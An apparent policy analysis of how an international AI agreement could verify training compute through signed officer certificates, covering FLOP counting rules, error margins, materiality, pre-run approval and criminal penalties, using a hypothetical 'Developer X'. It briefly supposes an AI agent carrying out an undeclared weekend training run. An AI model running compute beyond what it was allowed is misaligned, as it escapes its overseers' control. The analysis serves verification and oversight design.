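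The two regulators now differ on which group executives should count. The FCA would count a group executive only if they have significant influence and hold one of a few listed posts, such as chief executive, finance chief, risk chief, chair or head of compliance. None of the listed posts is technical, so under a similar rule for AI, a parent company's chief scientist could direct X's training runs without answering for them. According to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026), the PRA would keep a category for people who have influence but no listed post, and would require firms to notify it of them. The PRA's version suits AI better, because titles at a research company may not show who controls the chips.

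An executive who lives abroad is harder to reach with a criminal penalty than with a regulatory one, because a regulator can put pressure on the local firm, while a criminal court generally needs the defendant to be present. The implementing law could require the main signatory to live in the country, but the group might then appoint a local figurehead with no authority over training. If a firm has not put forward someone who performs a senior role from elsewhere in the group, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can identify that person itself, and the firm must then apply for their approval. The PRA expects to use this power only in exceptional cases. An AI authority with a similar power could reject the figurehead and name the executive who gives the orders.

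If the developer is part of a ministry or a state laboratory, the laboratory's director is the nearest equivalent of a chief executive and should sign. The official who allocates the laboratory's chips should also sign, since the director may not know what other state bodies do with them. These signatures could expose a director who deceives the government, but not a government that is cheating on the agreement.

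### An allocation for Developer X

In this illustration, X's chief executive signs the full certificate, and five other people sign supporting statements about the parts they know. Knowingly signing a false supporting statement is also an offence.

| Signatory | What they vouch for |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | The whole certificate |
| Head of computing infrastructure | The home cluster's logs are complete, and the limit on job size was in force all quarter |
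| Chief scientist | Annex B describes the recorded runs correctly |
| Finance chief | Annex A matches the company's leases, cloud contracts and electricity bills |
| Head of the foreign subsidiary | The records for its 500 chips are complete |
| Chief compliance officer | The inquiry in Annex C took place as described, with any disagreements attached |

Outside directors do not certify the facts. An independent committee of the board appoints the compliance officer, sets their pay, and alone can dismiss them. Any refusal to sign goes to the committee and the authority at the same time. The compliance officer can halt a run for 72 hours, and only the chief executive can restart it sooner, and must do so in writing. For the 1,000 rented chips, X's staff can vouch for the jobs they submitted, but they need the cloud provider's records to check that the list is complete.

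Suppose the agent's weekend run takes place on day 60. The head of infrastructure finds it in the logs on day 70 and tells the chief executive, who tells no one else and leaves for a competitor on day 80. The handover certificate the chief executive signs for the first 80 days does not mention the run. The chief operating officer, whom X had named as deputy, takes over.

When the inquiry begins, the head of infrastructure supplies complete logs and the compliance officer's team spots the run. The deputy can then declare it, late but truthfully, and the former chief executive has signed a false statement. If the head of infrastructure had deleted the run's entry from the logs, the deputy would probably have signed a false certificate without knowing. The people to prosecute would then be the head of infrastructure, for vouching that the logs were complete, and the former chief executive, for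 the handover certificate.

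## How accurate the compute figures must be

Developer X declared a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and its chief executive certified that the figure was within the permitted tolerance. The figure rests on an estimate that the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed. If they actually ran at 50 percent, the run used 10^24 FLOP, which is the ceiling in the MIRI draft. An implementing law therefore has to specify how companies calculate compute, how much error is allowed in a certified figure, and what an officer must do on discovering a mistake.

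### Two ways of counting

One method is the hardware formula already used for X's run. The other starts from the model. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). That gives

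training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose X's model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.9 trillion tokens.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 4,000 chips × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 505,440 seconds | 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Model | 6 × 70 billion × 1.9 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The match is reassuring only if the two results are independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second, using the same factor of six. If X's engineers did that, the two rows contain the same measurement in two forms. To serve as a check, the utilisation figure has to come from a separate source, such as counters on the chips.

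### Where the counts go wrong

The model formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering their full parameter count would overstate the total compute, perhaps several times over.

Tokens are easy to miscount too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Someone who counted the dataset only once would get about 10^21 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold in the MIRI draft.

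Utilisation is the least reliable input to the hardware formula. In another example, the European Commission takes a model that used 370,000 hours on H100 chips, assumes 50 percent utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40 percent, the result would have been 5.3 × 10^23. The peak speed can also be wrong. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so an engineer who uses the wrong line of the data sheet will be wrong by a factor of two.

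Besides these mistakes, compute figures also differ because the published counting rules disagree about what to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives the view of an industry body founded by large AI developers. Its members would generally gain from a narrow count.

| Item | MIRI draft | EU guidelines | Industry brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operation | Counts as one | Counts as one | Counts as one |
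| 32-bit operation | Probably counts as two | Counts as one | Counts as one |
| Work repeated to save memory | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |
| Discarded attempts | Probably count | Excluded if they add nothing to the model | Excluded |
| Generating training data | Probably excluded | Counts, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Accepted inaccuracy | None stated | 30% | Shortcuts that change the total by under 5% |

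Scher and colleagues count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a company can't shrink its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. The draft does not give the conversion for 32-bit operations. If each counts as two, a run of 6 × 10^23 operations at 32 bits would total 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the ceiling, while under the other two rules it would still total 6 × 10^23.

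Repeated work could matter even more to X. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so engineers can discard them and compute them again when needed. If X repeated the entire forward pass, its chips would do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six the formula assumes, and the total would be 1.06 × 10^24. The Commission and the Forum both exclude this extra work, the Forum because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The MIRI draft refers to "total operations" and does not mention the practice, so X might be in breach if the repeated work counts and comfortably within the limit if it doesn't.

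If a training run restarts, the hardware formula gives a higher figure than the model formula, because it includes the days of repeated work, while the model formula counts only the tokens used to train the finished model. This gap is innocent, but the officer should explain it in Annex B before an inspector asks about it.

The Commission counts the computation used to generate every sample, including rejected ones. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Suppose X's model wrote a trillion tokens of practice text and X kept a tenth of them. Generating text uses only the forward pass, so this took 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which raises X's total to 9.4 × 10^23. If X counted only the text it kept, it would add 1.4 × 10^22. The Commission excludes the computation that trained a parent model in distillation. It also excludes the computation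 used to generate publicly available text, because that text may be impossible to tell from other public text.

A tolerance should cover measurement error, not these disagreements. A company allowed to choose its own counting rule can change its figure by a third without making any measurement error. The treaty should set the counting rules in an annex, with worked examples like the Commission's, and the certificate should state which version of the rules the company used.

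### Forty percent or fifty

Take X's run again, with the same chips and the same 5.85 days, but with a true utilisation of 50 percent:

4,000 × 989 trillion × 0.50 × 505,440 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The true total is 25 percent above the declared one, and any further error would put the run over the ceiling.

An error of this size should be detectable. A model with 70 billion parameters would have to process about 2.4 trillion tokens to use 10^24 FLOP, half a trillion more than X declared. Unless the chips were doing other work, such as repeating calculations to save memory, the token count and the hardware reading would disagree. This is a good reason to require companies to file both figures from separate records. Comparing them would reveal an honest mistake in either one, and a dishonest company would have to falsify both consistently.

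The Commission lets developers use any method, provided that in their "best judgement" the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. If a law on officer certificates borrowed that margin, X's declared 8 × 10^23 could stand for a true figure as high as 1.04 × 10^24. The chief executive's statement about tolerance would be true and the run would be illegal. The highest declared figure that guarantees compliance is

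10^24 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission's margin is a share of the reported figure. If the law instead allowed an error of 30 percent of the true figure, the highest safe declaration would drop to 7.0 × 10^23.

The European margin suits a different purpose. Under the AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer that slightly exceeds that threshold has missed some obligations but can still meet them, whereas a run slightly over the MIRI draft's ceiling has already produced a model that the agreement exists to prevent. The Commission also justifies its margin partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before training is complete, which doesn't apply to a quarterly certificate about a finished run.

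### Which errors are material

American securities law uses materiality to decide which errors in company statements matter. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about documents sent to shareholders before a vote, the US Supreme Court held that a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would have mattered to a reasonable shareholder's choice of how to vote. The test sets no percentage above which an error becomes material.

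According to Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements*, accountants traditionally treated errors of less than 5 percent of net income as immaterial, and auditors often let them pass. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, took the view that accountants and auditors should not rely exclusively on such benchmarks, because a small misstatement can still be material. According to Mondaq, the staff still accepted 5 percent as a starting point.

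Under an AI agreement, materiality would be judged from the standpoint of a competent verifier instead of a reasonable shareholder. An error would be material if there was a substantial likelihood that the correct figure would have changed what the verifier did, for example by leading it to refuse approval or send inspectors. Suppose a company declares that a run used 2 × 10^23 FLOP when it really used 2.5 × 10^23. The true figure is 25 percent higher, but the run needed approval and monitoring either way, so the error is probably not material. If another company declares 9.95 × 10^23 and the true figure is 1 percent higher, the error is material because the run was over the ceiling.

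The materiality test is vague, and an executive who faces prison deserves to know in advance which errors count. A law could reduce the vagueness by listing errors that are always material, such as one that moves a run across a threshold or leaves out a covered cluster, and applying the general test to everything else. Under that test, one wrong serial number would usually be immaterial, but two hundred in the same building might be material because they could hide a missing set of chips. The law firm WilmerHale draws a similar point from the SEC bulletin, which requires companies to judge misstatements both individually and together.

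### What nuclear inspectors do with a discrepancy

Nuclear inspectors also deal with declared quantities that never quite match the measured ones. They call the difference material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely zero, even at an honestly run plant, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain. A large difference is a reason to investigate but does not prove theft.

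Percentages can mislead, so inspectors have to consider the absolute size of the error. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs.

The nearest equivalent for AI is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls its last step, showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying chip activity. One likely reason is that the result depends on the utilisation the verifier assumes. If X's home cluster ran all quarter at 40 percent utilisation and X declared every operation, a verifier who assumed 50 percent would still find 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for, enough for three runs at the ceiling.

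Baker and colleagues want verifiers to assume that developers use their computing power efficiently, but accept that honest developers may then be unable to account for all of it. They suggest basing the assumption on the best utilisation achievable in practice, and perhaps giving developers technical help to reach it.

The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect because inspectors who doubt the closing stock of plutonium can weigh it again, but they cannot remeasure chip-hours that have already passed. X's logs therefore have to be good from the start, and an error margin wide enough to excuse poor logs would remove much of the reason to improve them.

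### Choosing the margin

The table compares four possible margins. The last column shows how large X's run would have been if its declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP was too low by the full margin.

| Margin | Highest declaration that guarantees compliance with the ceiling | Possible true size of X's run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the true figure | 7.0 × 10^23 | 1.14 × 10^24 |
| 30% of the declared figure | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.04 × 10^24 |
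| A fixed 10^23 FLOP | 9.0 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| 5% of the declared figure | 9.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |

A fixed margin limits how much computing an error can hide. But a margin of 10^23 FLOP would be absurd for small runs, since a company could declare 2 × 10^22 for a run six times as large. A percentage margin grows with the run, as does the error from misjudging utilisation. It seems best to use a percentage for each run and a fixed amount for the computing left unexplained at the end of the quarter, because the danger there depends on how large a run it could hide.

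The allowed error need not be the same for every run. If the declared figure is below 77 percent of a limit, the true figure could be 30 percent higher and still be under the limit. An implementing law could therefore allow a 30 percent error in general but only 5 percent when the declared figure is between 77 and 100 percent of a limit. The rule would work equally well for the reporting threshold if companies also had to declare runs that came close to it. When a margin changes at a fixed point, companies usually have a reason to declare figures just on the lenient side. They would gain little by doing so here, because a company whose run had broken the ceiling could not declare a figure below 77 percent of it without an error of more than 30 percent.

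X's run falls in the strict zone. If utilisation was really 50 percent, the error in the certificate was five times the permitted margin, although the officer may have been innocent.

Developers may object that nobody can measure a training run to within 5 percent. The Forum accepts shortcuts that change the total by less than that, which suggests its members think about margins of that size. But those shortcuts simplify the formula, so accepting them is only weak evidence about the errors that faulty logs would cause. A company that can't manage 5 percent could still keep its runs below 7.7 × 10^23. Losing nearly a quarter of the computation that the treaty allows would give it a decent incentive to buy better monitoring.

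The margin could reasonably be wider for overstatement than for understatement, at perhaps 15 percent, but it should not be unlimited. A company that declares too much has not hidden a breach of the ceiling, but the excess could hide other runs. If X's declared run had really used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the inflated figure would account for the chip time of twenty other runs at the reporting threshold.

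### Correcting a figure

Twenty days after X submits its certificate, an engineer finds that the monitoring software had been reporting utilisation 11 percentage points too low. The true figure was 51 percent, and the run used 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. The chief executive signed in good faith and now knows that the certificate is false.

The law should require officers to correct an error within a short period of discovering it, say fourteen days, and treat deliberate silence after that as seriously as a false certificate. It should also protect officers who correct promptly, even if the offence covers only knowing falsehood, because an honest officer can't be sure that a prosecutor will believe them, and a cautious lawyer might advise saying nothing. For example, it could bar prosecutors from using a prompt correction as evidence that the officer knew the truth when signing.

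If protection for corrected figures were too generous, officers could lie and then correct the figure when they heard that inspectors were coming. Protection should therefore apply only if the original error was honest and the authority received the correction before it had asked about the run or announced an inspection. The authority should also keep a record of corrections. A company that has to raise its figures four quarters in a row may have poor software or may not take reporting seriously, and either would justify an inspection.

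Even if the officer is protected, the run would still be unlawful and the state would still have to report it to the secretariat. The MIRI draft's article on training does not specify what happens to a finished model. If X expects to lose the model, its staff have a reason not to look hard for errors, even if the law protects the chief executive. Letting a company keep the model after an honest overshoot of a few percent, subject to inspection, would encourage more corrections. It would also slightly raise the ceiling in practice, and states that regard the ceiling as a safety limit may refuse to allow it.

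### Figures chosen to fit

A company may plan a training run to finish just under a limit. If it uses 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP and declares that figure, it has stayed within what the treaty allows. The problem arises when a company adjusts the declared figure to fit the limit instead of adjusting the run.

Suppose X's patchy records are consistent with any utilisation from 40 to 50 percent. The engineers' best estimate is 47 percent, which gives 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP. With a 5 percent margin, that is close to the highest safe declaration. Somebody suggests entering 42 percent instead, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the law allowed a 30 percent margin, the lower figure would be well within that margin, and the certificate would be literally true.

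Before the SEC's staff issued their bulletin, its chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained of the same trick in company accounts. In remarks quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, he described companies that deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. He said materiality was "not a bright line cutoff of three or five percent". WilmerHale notes that under the bulletin a deliberate misstatement may break the rules on keeping accurate books even when it is too small to be material.

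A tolerance for AI should likewise excuse errors and never choices. The illustrative certificate needs another sentence for this purpose:

> Each figure in Annex B is the company's best estimate, and nobody chose a method or an input to bring a figure below a limit.

The Commission's phrase about "best judgement" has some of the same effect, since a developer who believes the figure is 47 percent and reports 42 has not used its best judgement. The new sentence is partly about people's reasons, so it is harder to disprove than a number. Patterns across several runs can help show that it is false. If honest errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that eight declared runs in a row all come out too low is 1 in 256. But errors are often not independent. The same faulty software would lower all eight figures without anybody intending it.

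Better evidence would come from the utilisation figure the company used for other purposes. X's engineers had to assume one when they reserved the cluster and told management how long the run would take. If they assumed 47 percent then and later entered 42 percent in Annex B, with no measurement to justify the change, the chief executive should ask them why before signing.

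## Certifying before a training run or after it

The illustrative certificate describes a quarter that has already ended. But under the MIRI draft, runs as large as Developer X's need approval before they start, so somebody at X also has to vouch for a plan. A pre-run certificate for X's declared run might say (again, the wording is only an illustration):

> I certify on behalf of the company that:
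>
> 1. The company plans one training run on the 4,000 chips listed in Annex D, and expects it to use 8 × 10^23 FLOP.
> 2. Annex D correctly describes those chips, the code, the data and the starting model.
> 3. The company has no plan to extend the run, even if the early results are good.

Inspectors can check the description of the chips, code and data on the day they receive it. The other two statements are about what X intends. They remain true even if the run later uses more computation than X expected, provided that X actually had that plan when the officer signed. But the figures in a periodic certificate can be wrong whatever the officer believed or intended.

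A company's plan may also be hard to establish. X's chief executive might sincerely expect the run to last 5.85 days while the engineers prepare for eight. The chief scientist should therefore sign a supporting statement about the plan, as they would for the list of finished runs.

### A run that lasts too long

Suppose X certifies this plan, gets its approval and starts training. On day five the model is still improving quickly, and the research team lets the run continue for a full eight days (691,200 seconds):

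4,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 691,200 ≈ 1.09 × 10^24 FLOP

The run has exceeded the draft's ceiling. Whether the pre-run certificate was false when the officer signed it depends on what X intended at the time.

The certificate was true if nobody thought of an extension until day five, and false if the team meant to train for eight days all along. An eight-day plan would probably have left traces. X might have reserved the cluster for eight days, or prepared 2.6 trillion tokens of text for a run that needed 1.9 trillion. Engineers also tend to make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, following a schedule they set in advance, and a schedule that ends on day eight would be evidence that they planned to train that long.

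The team might also have agreed beforehand to continue if the results were good. X could then argue that it planned a run of 5.85 days and only kept the option to extend it. The statement about extensions is meant to rule out that defence.

An unplanned extension is the most troubling case, because X can break the agreement's central rule on training without certifying anything false. X could truthfully report a run of 1.09 × 10^24 FLOP in its next periodic certificate, and the officer would not be liable under a law that punishes only false certificates.

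A duty to amend or stop would close this gap. Before a run exceeds its certified figure by more than the tolerance, the company would have to get an amended certificate approved or stop the run. With a 5 percent tolerance, X's limit would be 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which the run reaches about seven hours after its planned end. A prosecutor would not need to show what anyone intended at the start, since the logs record when the run passed the limit and the authority knows whether it had approved an amendment. X could also set its software to end the job at 2 trillion tokens, which is equivalent to the FLOP limit for a model of this size.

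An amendment could have allowed X to go up to, say, 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the eight-day run would still have been unlawful because it was over the ceiling.

The duty has to apply before the extra training starts, because when the planned 5.85 days are up, X is only 35 hours from the ceiling. A fourteen-day deadline may be reasonable for correcting a figure in a quarterly certificate, but this run would be over long before then.

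If the authority takes a week to answer, X's 4,000 chips sit idle, and X will soon start certifying 9.4 × 10^23 for every run, whatever it intends. The certificate should give both an expected figure and a maximum, and the authority should compare the expected figures with the actual ones over several runs. A developer that always asks for the maximum and uses half of it is not disclosing its real plans.

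### What each kind can catch

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want verification to give reliable warnings before a country has gained a meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. A pre-run certificate gives earlier warnings, but a periodic certificate gives more reliable ones.

| | Pre-run certificate | Periodic certificate |
|---|---|---|
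| Time to detection | Before training, if the plan itself breaks a rule | Weeks or months after the run |
| Chance of prevention | Good for declared runs, none for hidden ones | None for a finished run, though it may deter the next |
| Burden | One filing per run | One filing per period, however many runs |
| Commercial secrets | Reveals work that has not started | Reveals work that is often months old |
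| Ease of prosecution | Hard where the case turns on past intentions, easier with a duty to amend | Easier, since logs can disprove the figures |

The burden of pre-run certificates depends mainly on the reporting threshold. X's home cluster could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10^22 FLOP in a quarter, and no chief executive could review that many certificates carefully.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would both see a pre-run certificate, which could show a foreign state what X is about to build. X could submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and reveal the code only if inspectors later had doubts, but inspectors would then be approving code they hadn't seen. That may be tolerable for a FLOP ceiling, because inspectors mostly need to know the number of chips, the length of the run, the size of the model and the amount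 of text, but it would not be for a rule about training methods.

### American and European precedents

The US government has already tried asking AI developers about their plans. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing and planned training of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

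The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent selected companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024) covering training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Developer X would have been far below both thresholds.

A company above either limit would have had to email BIS a notice every quarter, fifteen days after the quarter ended. The notice would have covered the past quarter and plans for the next six months, so the one due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The company would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. A company that had reported once and had nothing new to declare would have had to affirm that for seven quarters in a row. This affirmation closely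 resembles the claim that no other run took place, though it makes little sense to let it lapse while a company still has the chips.

The proposal would have missed plans that a company made and carried out between two filing dates. A developer that decided on 16 April to do a run and finished it in June would not have had to report it until 15 July. The proposed text also did not require companies to tell BIS when a plan changed mid-quarter, so BIS would have learned of an overrun like X's only at the next filing.

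The text also did not require a named executive to sign. However, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that companies that failed to file could face criminal prosecution.

The United States has since dropped its rules. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, expected BIS to adopt some version of the proposal unless the next administration changed course, which it did. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) and directed officials to review everything the government had done under it. According to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, the proposed rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results both stopped that day.

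The European deadline is set in law and runs from an event rather than a calendar date. Under the AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold because they allocate computing power in advance.

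In its guidelines, the European Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the total and notify the Commission if it is going to exceed the threshold. This is close to a duty to amend. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

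But a European developer only has to give notice and can keep training, and the fine falls on the company. A two-week notice period would also be too long for an agreement with a ceiling. If X decided on day five to extend its run, a notice sent on the last permitted day would arrive eleven days after the run had ended.

### How often to file

Companies thought the American proposal asked for reports too often. Bullock notes that Anthropic wanted to report every six months and to have more time to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended annual reports and found no adequate justification for quarterly ones. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposal and urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

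The table shows how longer intervals would affect X, assuming certificates are due fifteen days after each period ends. The last column gives the number of 10^24 FLOP runs the home cluster could complete within one period.

| Filing | Average wait after a run ends | Longest wait | Runs at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 60 days | 106 days | 12 |
| Every six months | 106 days | 197 days | 24 |
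| Annual | 198 days | 380 days | 49 |

Annual filing would save less work than it seems to, because X has to keep its logs every day anyway. Officers would also have to vouch for events more than a year old, perhaps from before they took the job.

BIS estimated that its rule would cover no more than fifteen companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 83 hours per company each quarter if there were fifteen. An officer certificate would take more time, since an executive who risks prison will want a more careful inquiry than one who only has to answer a questionnaire. Even so, several hundred hours a quarter would be a small burden for a company running thousands of AI chips.

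MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggested basing the interval on the typical length of large training runs. That works well for the limits BIS proposed, because 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations. But the limits in the MIRI draft are far lower. X's cluster reaches the ceiling in about a week, and weekly certificates would soon become a formality. Quarterly filing seems a reasonable compromise, but it can't give early warning of runs this short.

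MIRI also proposed extra reports for significant unanticipated developments. An agreement could list several events that require a certificate within days, and a new cluster should be one of them. If X rents another 1,000 H100s on the first day of a quarter, it could complete three runs at the ceiling on them before it had to list them in Annex A. X should therefore certify a new cluster before using it. It should do the same when it sells or moves a cluster, so that the chips don't disappear from one company's list before they appear on another's.

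### The case for requiring both

The argument for having both kinds of certificate has five premises:

1. Once a run above the ceiling has finished, the model exists and people can copy it.
2. The authority can prevent this only if it learns of the run before it ends.
3. A pre-run certificate gives the authority that chance.
4. Plans change, and a company that hides a run files no plan for it, so a pre-run certificate cannot show what actually happened.
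5. A periodic certificate makes an officer account for the whole quarter, including any run that nobody declared in advance.

The third premise is the most doubtful. A company that intends to exceed the ceiling will not say so in a certificate, so advance filing mostly prevents miscalculations, careless extensions and disputes over what counts as one run. Those could well be the most common breaches, but they are not the worst. A pre-run certificate still makes a dishonest developer commit early to an account that may conflict with the logs. The fifth premise also has limits, since an officer cannot report a run that someone has hidden from them.

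The argument is also much weaker for small runs, because they are far from the ceiling. A sensible rule might require a separate pre-run certificate for each run above 10^23 FLOP and let a company cover its smaller reportable runs with one certificate a month. X's home cluster could fit at most 124 runs of 10^23 FLOP into a quarter. The periodic certificate should then list every plan with its result, including plans that X cancelled, because X could use an approved run that never happened to hide another one.

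Some will object that advance approval shifts responsibility from the officer to the regulator. If inspectors have read and approved the company's plan, the officer can tell a court that the regulator knew about the run, a defense that would not be available without advance approval. The regulator may also be slow to investigate, since an inquiry could expose its own mistake.

How much responsibility shifts depends on what X disclosed. If X described its run honestly and the authority misapplied the counting rules, the mistake is the authority's, and punishing the officer for it would be wrong. If X lied about the number of chips, the approval should give no protection, because it was based on the lie. The written approval should therefore list the facts the inspectors relied on and state that they have not verified the rest.

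The authority's reluctance to investigate is harder to deal with. Giving a separate body the decision to prosecute would help. Since American and Chinese inspectors would both have approved X's run, at least one of their governments would have little reason to protect the company, though both might prefer not to admit that they had missed something.

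## Making a false certificate a crime

A prosecutor can charge an officer only if the implementing law creates an offence. The law could create three offences: breaking the agreement's rules, certifying falsely, and failing to certify. Developer X's earlier difficulties show why a state might want all three.

X's eight-day run exceeded the ceiling, but X reported it truthfully, so prosecutors could charge X only if exceeding the ceiling were itself a crime. A chief executive who knew about the AI agent's weekend run and certified that there were no undeclared runs would have lied. If the law punished lying but not failing to file, the same executive could avoid prosecution by not filing the certificate.

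Lawmakers have to set the penalties for filing a false certificate and for filing none together. If the penalty for filing none is much lighter, guilty officers will file nothing. If the penalties are equal, an honest officer who doubts the figures has no safe choice and may sign in the hope that they are right. The law could instead let that officer file a signed notice naming the statements they decline to certify. An officer would then commit the offence of not filing only by submitting neither a certificate nor a notice. A notice would probably bring inspectors to X, so it would be little use to a company with something to hide.

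### What a prosecutor has to prove

Suppose X's chief executive hears about the weekend run on day 70, stays in the job, and signs the quarterly certificate anyway. To convict them of false certification, a prosecutor would have to prove four things.

| Element | What it means here | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The chief executive certified that no undeclared reportable run took place | The signed certificate |
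| Falsity | The weekend run used more than 10^22 FLOP | Job logs and utilisation readings |
| Materiality | The truth would have changed what a competent verifier did | The agreement's approval rules |
| Mental element | The chief executive knew about the run when signing | Messages, meeting notes, colleagues' testimony |

The law also has to set a penalty, which a judge would apply after a conviction.

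Whether a certificate is false can depend on an estimate. The weekend run's 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP assumes 40 percent utilisation. At 35 percent, the total would have been just under 10^22, so the run would not have been reportable and the certificate would have been true. Inspectors can act on a best estimate, but a criminal court needs far more certainty, and defence lawyers would challenge the utilisation figure. Prosecutors would do better to choose cases far from a threshold.

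Even then, the mental element is usually the hardest to prove.

### Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The best-known offence of this kind is section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has been law in the United States since July 2002. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002), officers had to sign their companies' reports before the act, but by signing they did not attest that the contents were accurate. Shortly before the act passed, the SEC ordered the top executives and finance officers of the 947 largest companies to certify recent reports.

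Section 906 made false certification a crime. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must both provide a certificate with every periodic report that contains financial statements. An earlier Senate version would have required the chairman of the board to sign too, according to a securities law committee of the American Bar Association (2003).

The two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that it "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's financial condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to 20 years and $5 million.

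Section 906 applies its materiality test only to the statement about fair presentation. Read literally, it could send an officer to prison for certifying full compliance while knowing of some trivial defect in the paperwork. *How CEOs, CFOs Can Avoid Criminal Exposure Under Sarbanes-Oxley Certification Provisions*, a Business Crimes Bulletin article that three Kirkland & Ellis lawyers wrote soon after the act passed, doubted that courts would accept that reading but could not rule it out. X's illustrative certificate has a similar problem, because its statement that Annex A lists every cluster makes no exception for unimportant ones. The simplest fix is to put materiality into the offence, so that it applies to every statement in the certificate.

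The law can put the knowledge requirement in the criminal offense rather than in the certificate. A certificate that read "to my knowledge, no other run took place" would give a foreign government less information than a flat statement that none did. The American Bar Association's committee pointed out that a criminal charge implies a knowledge requirement even when the certificate doesn't mention one. Its members worried instead that investors in civil suits might treat a flat statement as a guarantee. An AI law could keep the flat statement and bar private claims based on it.

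### Knowing and wilful

Congress did not explain how a wilful false certificate differs from a knowing one. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" normally requires only knowledge of the facts, while "willfully" requires knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The Kirkland & Ellis lawyers argued that this distinction made little difference under section 906, because an officer who knows that a report fails the legal requirements already knows that certifying it is unlawful.

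Applied to X's weekend run, an offence with the same wording would probably work as follows.

| What X's chief executive did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Knew of the run, knew that a false certificate was a crime, and signed | Wilful, up to 20 years |
| Knew of the run but not that a false certificate was a crime | Perhaps knowing, up to 10 years |
| Suspected a run and told staff not to send the logs | Probably knowing |
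| Saw a warning about unexplained chip time and signed without asking | Probably no offence |
| Read a careful inquiry that had missed the run | No offence |

The executive who refused to look at the logs is at risk because courts have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge under other criminal statutes. Joe Biden, then a senator and the main author of section 906, told the Senate that the section would not punish people for "ignorance, mistake, accident or even sloppiness", but also warned executives not to bury their heads in the sand.

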